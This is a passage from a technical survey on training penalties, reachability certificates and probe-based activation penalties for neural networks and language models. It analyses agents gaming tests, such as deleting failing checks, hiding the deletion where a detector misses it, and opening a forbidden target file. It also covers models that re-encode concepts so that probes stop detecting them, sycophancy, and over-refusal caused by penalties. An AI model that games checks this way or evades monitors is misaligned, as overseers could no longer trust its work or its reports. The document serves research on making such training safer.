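Unlike the others, its training loss penalises the total width of the reachable sets, wherever they lie, and does not include a forbidden region. A planner accounts for the region later, when it compares possible action sequences and penalises those whose reachable sets violate a constraint, so designers can move an obstacle without retraining the network. In simulated tests with large disturbances, this planner succeeded more often than an ordinary planner with ordinarily trained models. On a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block, it replanned about ten times a second, though Shen and Chou describe that test as qualitative.

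The largest test was a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. DiffReach took 0.20 seconds to compute its reachable sets over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. In the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling can miss the extremes, so the true ratio is at most 1.37. The bounds were looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, where the sets for the hand's position were 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the sampled range. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced this to about 1.5 times.

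The following table compares the main tests.

| Method | System | State variables | Horizon | Computing time | Overlap with the forbidden region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Kousik | Double integrator | 2 | Unlimited | 12.6 s to train | None |
| Chung and Kousik | Drifting car | Position only | One manoeuvre | 13.7 s to train | None, given the estimated model error |
| Vlantis and colleagues | Rectangular robot | 3 | 1 step | Not reported | Reduced by 31 to 85% |
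| Chaudhury and colleagues | Unicycle | 3 | 24 steps | Not reported | None |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Quadrotor | 6 | 20 steps | Not reported | None |
| Shen and Chou | Ten-joint arm | 40 | 100 steps | 0.05 to 0.39 s per calculation | Not tested |
| Shen and Chou | Six quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps | 0.20 s per calculation | Not tested |

The last two rows give only the speed and tightness of the calculation, so they do not show that training can keep a system with 72 state variables out of a forbidden region.

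### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one network with fixed weights, one model of the dynamics, one set of starting states, one range of disturbances, one forbidden region and one length of time. Further training changes the weights, so designers have to repeat the check.

The model of the dynamics is often the weakest of these conditions. In the first example, the shelf robot ended up no further than 1.1 under the trained controller. If its wheels can slip by up to 0.15 metres, the robot may reach 1.25 and fall, even though the proof is correct. The usual remedy is to enlarge the forbidden region by the largest possible model error. Here the enlarged region would have started at 1.05, so the check would have failed and training would have continued.

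This remedy requires a limit on the error, which is hard to find for a learned model. For the drifting car, Chung and Kousik compared the model's predictions with sampled motions and used the largest difference as the limit. A larger error between the samples would invalidate the certificate, so the certificate still depends on sampling. The guarantees from DiffReach likewise apply to the learned dynamics. Shen and Chou suggest adding error limits from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a limit that new errors will stay within with a chosen probability.

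In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) work backwards from a target, computing at each step a set of safe states from which some allowed control leads into the next set despite disturbances. They then train a network to steer towards the centre of the next set. The sets prove that a safe control exists, but not that the network will choose it, so Xu and colleagues check the controller itself with conformal prediction. This gives a statistical guarantee, which can show that the system will rarely reach a forbidden region, but not that it can't. The guarantee also normally assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.

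A certificate also doesn't cover starts outside the stated set. In the first example, a robot that starts at 1.1 goes over the ledge in one step. Designers can't enlarge the starting set to cover every case, because it has to stay inside the viability kernel. Chung and Kousik's method can't determine whether a safe solution exists, so a long run without success may mean that the problem is impossible or that the settings are poor.

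Loose bounds can prevent designers from getting a certificate, though any valid certificate they do get still holds. The bounds tend to loosen over time, because each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before. Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor calculations to five times the original horizon. With the continuous-time controller, 42% of the runs ended with infinitely large sets and so gave no guarantee. Splitting the starting set reduced this share to 24%. Among the remaining runs, the median volume was still about six times that of the sampled set.

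Chaudhury and colleagues avoided this growth in one test by training the unicycle to settle into a forward-invariant set. The box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the proof covered all later times without computing more steps. But the box was 5.5 units long and the goal was 1 unit across, so the proof shows only that the unicycle stays near the goal.

All these methods need a forbidden region that someone can write down as a set. Inequalities can easily describe a wall or a speed limit, but "text that would help a poisoner" is harder to define because it depends on what the text means. A threshold on a probe's score, which is a weighted sum of activations, does define a set. However, the certificate would then cover only the score, and the model could still produce harmful text that scores low. The starting set is also hard to write down, because for a language model it would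 have to contain every prompt a user might write.

### How large the certified systems are

The exact method has certified networks of up to 240 neurons, and computing time is the main obstacle to larger ones. One training iteration took 1.2 seconds with 120 neurons and 11.9 seconds with 240. Almost all of that time went on computing the gradient, which requires matrix inversions whose running time grows with the cube of the problem's size. If that growth continued, an iteration with 2,400 neurons would take more than three hours. The method also works only for fully connected ReLU networks, though Chung and Kousik expect others can extend it to convolutional and recurrent ones.

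Looser bounds allow larger state spaces but have not yet allowed much larger networks. Chaudhury and colleagues' quadrotor controller had 96 hidden neurons, and the network in DiffReach's speed test had 288. Large language models have millions of neurons and use attention layers, which the exact method cannot represent.

Methods that directly compute the doomed states reach a limit even sooner. Derajić reports that grid-based solvers work only for robot models with few state variables. A learned substitute handles up to 13 state variables, but its outputs are only candidate safety boundaries and would need separate verification. The design does guarantee that the network never marks a position inside a known obstacle as safe, however wrong its estimate is, because the network can only subtract from the measured distance to the obstacle. This guarantee does not extend to the doomed states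 around the obstacle.

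## What does a penalty change inside the network?

The certificates so far cover networks of a few hundred neurons, so in a language model, what a penalty rules out depends on how training changes the weights. The usual training rule makes penalised actions less likely in situations like those the training runs visited. But researchers who looked inside language models after training against toxic text found that the parts that produce it were still there.

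### From the score to the weights

Let $S(\tau)$ be a trajectory's total score after the penalty. The penalised objective is then $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,S(\tau)$, and its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases $J$ fastest. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is the average of $S(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)$ over trajectories drawn from $p_\theta$.

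The probability of a trajectory is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. This leaves

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[S(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Training estimates this average from sampled runs. Most implementations replace $S$ with the advantage $A$, which is $S$ minus a baseline such as the average score. The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, but it makes the estimate less noisy. Each run pushes the log-probability of every action in it up if the run's advantage is positive and down if it's negative.

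The penalty affects the weights only through the number $A$, which in the simplest version is the same for every step of the run. If a coding agent reads the task, runs the tests and then deletes the failing check, the gradient from that run pushes down the probability of reading the task as well as of deleting the check. Over many runs the first effect mostly cancels, because successful runs also begin by reading the task. But the formula doesn't measure whether the network can still delete a check. The objective doesn't distinguish between a change to the weights that removes this ability and one that only makes the agent less likely to use it, if both lower the probability of the sampled run equally.

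Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, uses the average score of several attempts at the same prompt as its baseline. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) isolates the part of GRPO's gradient that comes from attempts with negative advantages. Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts. Two honest successes score 1, an honest failure scores 0, and an attempt that edits the tests scores −1 after a penalty of 2. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives advantages of 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. GRPO usually divides these by the group's standard deviation, which gives about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

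With a penalty of 100, the same calculation gives 0.59, 0.59, 0.56 and −1.73. The training signal against the edit is hardly stronger, but the honest failure now gets almost as much credit as the honest successes. Under this method, a very large penalty mainly shrinks the difference in credit between good and bad honest work.

The last layer shows how the gradient turns into changed weights. By this point the network has encoded the text so far as a vector $h$. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per token, which gives each token a score $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) follows the GRPO gradient back through these steps. Apart from some scaling and clipping, the gradient for logit $k$ after the model samples token $a$ is

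$$A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[k=a]-p_k\big),$$

and row $k$ of $W$ moves along $h$ in proportion to it. When $A$ is negative, the row for the sampled token moves away from $h$ and every other row moves towards it.

This update also changes the logits in another situation, with vector $h'$, in proportion to the dot product of $h$ and $h'$. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the logits in the second situation change by 90% as much as in the first. A penalty for editing tests in one kind of project therefore carries over to another kind to the extent that the network represents the two similarly.

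*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extends this analysis to all the weights. It shows that training on one example changes the model's predictions on another by approximately the product of three terms. The first depends on the model's current probabilities, the second on how similarly the network's weights respond to the two inputs, and the third on the loss. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on a 4 also changes the predictions for a 9, because the two look alike, but hardly changes those for dissimilar digits.

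### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so when a penalty lowers the probability of one action, the total probability of the others must rise. Suppose the coding agent has three ways to pass its tests. It deletes the failing check openly with probability 0.60, hides the deletion inside a helper file with probability 0.30, and repairs the program with probability 0.10. All three receive the same task reward, and the detector flags only the open deletion.

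If training removed the open hack and rescaled the rest, the disguised hack would rise to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and honest work to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so three quarters of the runs would still be hacks. This distribution is also the exact optimum for an unlimited penalty on the open hack when the objective includes the usual term penalising departure from the original model.

Gradient steps on the penalty alone give a worse result, because each step against the open hack raises the other two logits in proportion to their current probabilities. A step of size 1 lowers the open hack's logit by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and raises the disguised hack's logit by 0.30 and honest work's by only 0.10. The new probabilities are about 0.44 for the open hack, 0.44 for the disguised hack and 0.12 for honest work, so the ratio of disguised hacks to honest work grows from 3 to 3.7. It keeps growing as training continues.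 The table shows the path for many very small steps.

| Open hack | Disguised hack | Honest work | Honest work under simple rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Total hacking rises from 90% to 96% and honest work falls by more than half, but a developer who relied on the detector would see hacking fall from 60% to 1%. If the detector caught both hacks and penalised them equally, honest work would be the only option whose logit rose.

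Real models do not have one logit per strategy, and other parts of the reward may favour honest work, so the table shows only a tendency. The same tendency holds for individual tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that when a model samples a token other than its most likely one and receives a negative update, the most likely token's logit rises the most. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this rich-get-richer dynamic takes probability away from less likely but valid lines of reasoning, so the model stops exploring them.

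### Squeezing and displacement

Much of the detailed evidence on negative gradients comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

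where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to that copy, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO needs no reward or detector during training, but it pushes down the rejected response much as a penalty pushes down a sampled run.

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 1 to 5 and the loss falls, even though the model now gives the preferred response half as often. Several groups had noticed that both probabilities tend to fall during DPO. Ren and Sutherland found that every response they tracked became less likely, and asked which outputs had become more likely instead.

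A penalty can produce what is called the squeezing effect. A negative gradient on one output of a softmax always lowers that output's probability and raises that of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs often become less likely too, especially if the model already puts most of its probability on one output and if the penalised output was already unlikely. For example, if three outputs have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a step of size 1 against the last changes them to about 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. The middle output loses more than half of its probability, although it wasn't penalised.

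This suggests that penalties do the most unintended damage when they target text the model would hardly ever write. DPO often uses responses that people or other models wrote in advance, and the model being trained would often be very unlikely to produce them. A penalty on the policy's own runs mostly applies to likely behaviour, which weakens the effect but does not remove it, as the table above shows. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces squeezing in a plain logistic regression, without language or a deep network, and proposes shrinking the gradient when its target is already extremely unlikely.

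*SPS* (2026) extends the claim from single tokens to whole sequences. The extension depends on how the gradient acts through shared parameters, because lowering one sequence's score and rescaling would alone raise all the others in equal proportion. *Gradient Coupling* (2025), a paper on training agents, warns that squeezing can cause a negative gradient to make a mistake more likely.

Which outputs gain also depends on how the network represents them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to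 prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39.

The geometry of the output layer explains how this can happen. The loss moves $h$ along the difference between the two tokens' rows of $W$. Suppose that each row has two coordinates, one for negativity and one for everyday tone, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negativity. Adding this difference to $h$ changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it raises "Yes" even more.

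Razin and colleagues found the same failure in safety training. They used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard set of them fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then scored each pair by how similar the model's internal vectors for the two responses were. Removing the pairs with the most similar vectors prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an ordinary training term that rewards the preferred responses.

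Later work found a milder form of this effect in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that under GRPO the probability of correct answers often rises only marginally, and sometimes falls, because of negative gradients from wrong answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to trajectories with tool calls and finds that the effect is stronger when the wrong responses were unlikely or when their representations resemble those of correct ones.

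Penalised agent runs can easily meet the second condition, because a run that ends with the agent editing the tests may match an honest run until the last few steps. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update, which would let designers avoid penalising the steps that both runs share.

### What remains after training against toxicity

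In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer adds vectors to a running total called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the final total. Many of these vectors come from neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly the current stream activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation.

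The researchers first trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless comments, using a set of 561,808 comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe, and many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. When they subtracted one such vector during generation, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector contributed to toxic text.

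Next they built 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations and trained the model with DPO, which converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, with little loss of general language quality. Yet every parameter vector, including the toxic neurons' keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Small shifts across many neurons in earlier layers added up to an offset in the residual stream, which moved it out of the regions that activated the toxic neurons.

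To test this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that the shifted stream activated them again. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and language quality did not change. This shows that the toxic vectors still worked, but it is weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed them, because a tenfold amplification of these neurons might make any version of the model more toxic.

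In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested whether quieter toxic neurons explain the effect of DPO in four models. In each original model, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If the explanation were right, changing the toxic neurons alone should have reproduced most of the effect. The table gives average toxicity scores from an automated classifier different from the one Lee and colleagues used.

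| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction. The rest came from tiny changes throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons changed to output less in the toxic direction and the others changed to output more, leaving a net reduction.

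Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Changing all four groups matched or came close to the effect of DPO. But in GPT-2 Medium these groups contain about 57,500 of 98,304 neurons, so the result confirms that the mechanism is spread across many neurons.

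They also reproduced the effect without training, by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each in the direction that reduced toxicity. In all four models, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, though the generated text matched reference text slightly less well. One weakness of the analysis is that it treats toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron often pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another.

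The two studies disagree about how DPO makes toxic text rare, but they agree that it hardly changes the weights and leaves the network able to produce such text. Yang and colleagues infer that small disruptions anywhere in a network could bring the behaviour back. However, Lee's experiment changed the weights, which an ordinary user cannot do, so it does not show whether prompts alone can recover the behaviour.

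Both groups suspect that the weights stay close to the original because DPO ties the model to its frozen copy. If so, a penalty without such a tie might change the network more. The evidence covers only one method, one fairly simple kind of behaviour and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

Newer work suggests that findings about where a model processes toxicity may not apply to other models. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared how five small models processed toxic and neutral prompts. The largest differences were in the first few layers of TinyLlama and in late layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the neurons in those layers reduced the share of unsafe outputs by 6.4 and 5.6 percentage points, respectively. Editing only the attention components, which move information between tokens, increased it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. They did not study DPO, so their results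 neither replicate nor contradict the two earlier studies.

### How penalised robots represent danger

A penalty can also teach a network which states are dangerous. Many control algorithms learn to predict the future score for each state and action. The penalty changes these predictions, which can be badly wrong, as well as the network's choices.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents on a small grid island where entering the water incurred a penalty and ended the run. The agents earned a reward only at a goal square. Each run used one of four maps at random, so an agent could not memorise a route. Agents that saw only the map learned low values for every square, even those far from water. They ended up stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out.

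The researchers attribute this to penalties early in training, when the agent often falls into the water. The network generalises from those failures and assigns low values to the whole island. The agent then stops exploring, so it never collects the experience that would correct those values. When its input also included each square's distance to the nearest water, the agent learned low values beside the water and high values inland, and it reached the goal.

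That distance is seldom known in real tasks, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to predict how many steps remain before a failure. After each run, they label every state with the number of steps that passed before failure, or with a fixed maximum if the run had no failure. The policy receives the network's predictions as extra input. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, adding this network to a standard safe-learning algorithm reduced drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the final return from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving simulator, the average success rate rose from 9% to 47%, with wide variation between runs.

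These predictions reflect how past policies performed, so a state from which early policies usually failed can look dangerous even if a skilled policy could leave it safely. The backward reachable tube, by contrast, contains only states from which no policy can avoid the forbidden region.

Qadri and colleagues show that another method, inverse constraint learning, does recover the tube. Designers who cannot write down the forbidden region use this method to infer it from a safe expert's demonstrations. An algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. The classifier's output becomes a constraint on the next policy, and the process repeats. In the experiments, the algorithm enforced this constraint with a large penalty, so the classifier acted as the detector.

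The optimal classifier assigns each state the logarithm of a ratio: how often the learner visits the state divided by how often the expert does. A safe expert never enters the tube. If the learner still visits every state, the ratio is infinite throughout the tube and finite elsewhere, so the inferred constraint is the tube rather than the obstacle itself. The proof assumes exact optimisation and an expert random enough to visit every state outside the tube.

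Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. They trained on about 200 demonstrations from an agile car and about 200 from a less agile one, then compared the inferred constraints with separately computed tubes. The constraints approximated the tubes, with errors where the experts had seldom driven. The inferred region almost coincided with the obstacle for the agile car, and was visibly larger for the less agile car, which needed more room.

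An agile robot trained with a sluggish robot's constraint avoids states that it could have left safely. Training a sluggish robot with an agile robot's constraint is less harmful if the sluggish robot finds a best policy, because a best policy under a strict ban also stays out of the banned region's tube. Qadri and colleagues nevertheless expect excess caution when a constraint passes from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. This does not seem to follow from their assumption that the less agile system has the larger tube. Any policy that stays out of the larger tube also stays out of the smaller one, so the borrowed constraint forbids nothing that was safe.

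The risk is greater if the second robot uses the borrowed constraint only as an alarm, without retraining. At 2 metres per second, the robot in the earlier braking example needs 1 metre to stop, and one that brakes half as hard needs 2 metres. An alarm learned from the first robot would not sound when the second robot was 1.5 metres from the ledge, even though the second robot could no longer stop in time.

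## Can training penalise the representation itself?

Training against toxic text leaves the neurons that produce it in place, as the previous section showed. Designers can instead penalise the activations by adding to the training loss whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept in them. In recent experiments, these penalties nearly eliminated one form of cheating and made harmful answers rare, though one version also made models refuse many harmless questions. The concept usually stayed in the network, and sometimes moved where the original probe could no longer detect it.

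### Two ways to lower a probe's score

A probe can score a language model's activations after every token. Fel and colleagues define the cost of a policy as the discounted sum of these scores, averaged over its trajectories:

$$\omega(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t-1}\rho(z_t)\Big].$$

Here $z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, and $\rho$ turns it into a non-negative penalty. Training subtracts $\lambda\omega$ from the expected reward. The activations can come from the policy itself, a frozen copy of it, or another model that processes the same text.

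If they come from the policy, a change in its weights can lower the cost in two ways. Suppose that the policy cheats in a fraction $p$ of its runs, that a cheating run costs $c$, and that an honest run costs nothing. Then $\omega = pc$, and the product rule gives $\nabla\omega = c\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla c$. With $p = 0.2$ and $c = 5$, the cost is 1. Training can halve it by making the policy cheat half as often. It can also halve it by changing how the network encodes cheating runs, so that the probe scores them half as high, and the policy then cheats as often as before. The general gradient has the same structure:

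$$\nabla\omega=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\rho(z_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\Big]}_{\text{sampling part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\rho'(z_t)\,\nabla z_t\Big]}_{\text{encoding part}}.$$

The sampling part is the ordinary policy gradient, with the probe's penalty as a negative reward. It changes which trajectories the policy produces, while the encoding part changes the score of a given trajectory.

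Programmers can remove the encoding part of the update by stopping the gradient, which means treating the score as a constant. The encoding can still drift, because every update changes the weights that produce the next activations. If a frozen copy of the model supplies the activations, the policy can lower its score only by writing different text.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns from a fixed set of texts and samples no trajectories, so a penalty on its activations has only an encoding part.

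### Encoding harm without producing it

A model must recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. If requests for a poison recipe and a cake recipe produced identical activations, the later layers would compute the same response to both, and the model would refuse both or neither. A penalty that removed all information about harm from the activations would therefore leave the model unable to tell which requests to refuse.

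Fel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. One limits expression, which is how much a concept appears in a model's outputs or activations. The other limits reliance, which is how much the concept influences a decision. For example, a safe chatbot relies on its recognition of harm but does not express harm in its answers.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model can still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer act on that recognition. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, yet both models then complied with harmful requests about twice as often. A probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but a probe that predicted whether the model would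 refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

A penalty on reliance needs a measure of how much a decision depends on a concept. One that Fel and colleagues use is

$$\nu=\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle,$$

where $s$ is the decision score, $z$ the activation vector and $v$ the direction that encodes the concept. The first factor measures how much the score changes when the activation moves along $v$, and the other measures how far along $v$ it already lies. Training penalises the average of $\nu^2$. If a hiring score rises by 2 for each unit along the gender direction, and an applicant's activation lies 1 unit along it, the penalty is 4. Training can bring this to zero by making the score ignore the direction, or by removing gender from the activation.

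Both outcomes occurred in a vision network that had to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the network could classify the background instead of the bird. A penalty on the first factor alone reduced the network's reliance on the background but left the background encoded. When the penalty included both factors, the network largely stopped encoding the background. Most of the penalties raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

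### Cheating on a number puzzle

In their main test of an expression penalty, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The agent read the numbers from a file and submitted expressions. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. The agent could cheat by opening target.txt, which held the target, although the prompt prohibited this. A correct expression earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and less on later ones, such as 0.9 on the second.

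An agent could also earn the full reward without opening the file, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. The researchers count any solution found without the file as honest. A high honest rate therefore shows that the agent obeyed the instruction, but the rate may be high more because of this pattern than because the agent became better at solving problems.

A probe scored the activations at layer 19, and each run's score was the highest among its tokens. The researchers compared runs on the same puzzle in groups of 32 and subtracted up to 0.4 from a run's reward for each standard deviation its score was above the group's average. Runs with below-average scores gained reward. There was no penalty in any group whose runs all earned the same reward, so the method could not have corrected an agent that already cheated successfully on every first attempt. At the start,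 though, the agent opened the file in only about 15% of runs.

Ordinary training raised that share to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalising a random direction had the same result. Every version of the real penalty suppressed cheating within about ten updates, and by the end of training the agent solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. The researchers counted how often the agent opened the file, so these figures do not depend on the probe. Another method, which discarded cheating runs before each update, worked in only one of three attempts. Discarding a run removes its reward but does not discourage the agent from repeating it.

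The researchers then gave the trained agents chess puzzles, which none of them had trained on. A forbidden file held the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary Countdown training, the figures were 99% and 1%. After training with the penalty, the agents opened the file in at most 0.4% of puzzles. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when the penalty score came from the policy's own activations, and 71% when it came from a frozen model. The paper describes this frozen model as Qwen3.6-35B in one place and as the base model in others, so the use of a larger model may explain part of the advantage.

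The versions differed most in their effect on the probe, which the researchers tested by running transcripts from the original model through each trained network. When training included the encoding part of the gradient, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. In the other versions it was between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe fitted to the trained network reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so all the networks still distinguished forbidden file accesses from permitted ones.

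Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which develops methods of this kind, so replication by an outside group would make these results much more convincing.

### A reward for harmless answers

In a further experiment by Fel and colleagues, the harm score was the only reward, and a separate term kept the policy close to a teacher model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct altered to stop refusing. They compared two methods. One, already published, sends the gradient through a probe on the policy. The other uses a score from a frozen copy, which measures how far an activation lies along the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers.

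The table gives results on questions that were not used to choose which version of each model to report. A separate model judged harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. For the "compliant opening" column, the researchers wrote the first words of a cooperative answer for the model. The last column gives the original probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one (0.5 for guessing).

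| Model | Training | Harmfulness | With compliant opening | Safe questions answered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Gradient through probe | 0.21 | 0.22 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None | 0.72 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama | Gradient through probe | 0.30 | 0.26 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Frozen copy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

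The frozen score nearly eliminated harmful answers and left the original probe almost intact, but Mistral refused a third of the safe questions. These two methods differ in more than the gradient, so the researchers ran a direct comparison. To a loss based on the frozen copy, they added a gradient through the original probe on the policy's own activations. The original probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral and by 0.10 to 0.74 on Llama. They ran each setting only once.

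In this experiment, the discount factor $\gamma$ determined how far back training assigned blame for a harmful token, a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ tokens. Median harmfulness after training was between 0.02 and 0.07 for horizons of 1 to 10 tokens. It was higher, between 0.09 and 0.19, for a horizon of 100 tokens, because the blame spread over the whole opening of the answer.

Longer training damaged both versions. After 400 updates with the gradient passing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. The activations had also grown so large that many tokens passed a cut-off above which the training loss excluded them, and the model's text eventually became gibberish.

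With the frozen copy, the original probe still worked after 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the answers to harmful requests became long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of the safe questions. Freezing the copy stops the policy from changing how the copy encodes text, but the policy can still learn to produce useless text that scores well.

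### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A penalty on trajectories needs trajectories that visibly contain the fault. Fel and colleagues studied a case with almost no such trajectories. The language model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, during preference training with DPO. The researchers measured this by telling the model that its answers to factual questions were wrong and counting how often it changed them. A model that judged the training data flagged less than 1% of it as sycophantic, and it flagged rejected responses more often than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

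Training then penalised the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction in its activations. The decision score was the preference margin, or how strongly the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one, and the penalty applied to the part of this margin that depended on the direction. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the benchmark gains. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other ways of measuring reliance failed, including one that added noise along the same direction.

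The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated the cases perfectly. Copying the weights of five layers at or just below the penalised one into an ordinary DPO model produced about three quarters of the reduction.

### Holding a fine-tuned model to its original

Several groups have added activation penalties to supervised fine-tuning, where the gradient has only the encoding part. Their results depend heavily on how they chose what to penalise.

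Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a probe to recognise toxic responses and froze it. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments with the loss

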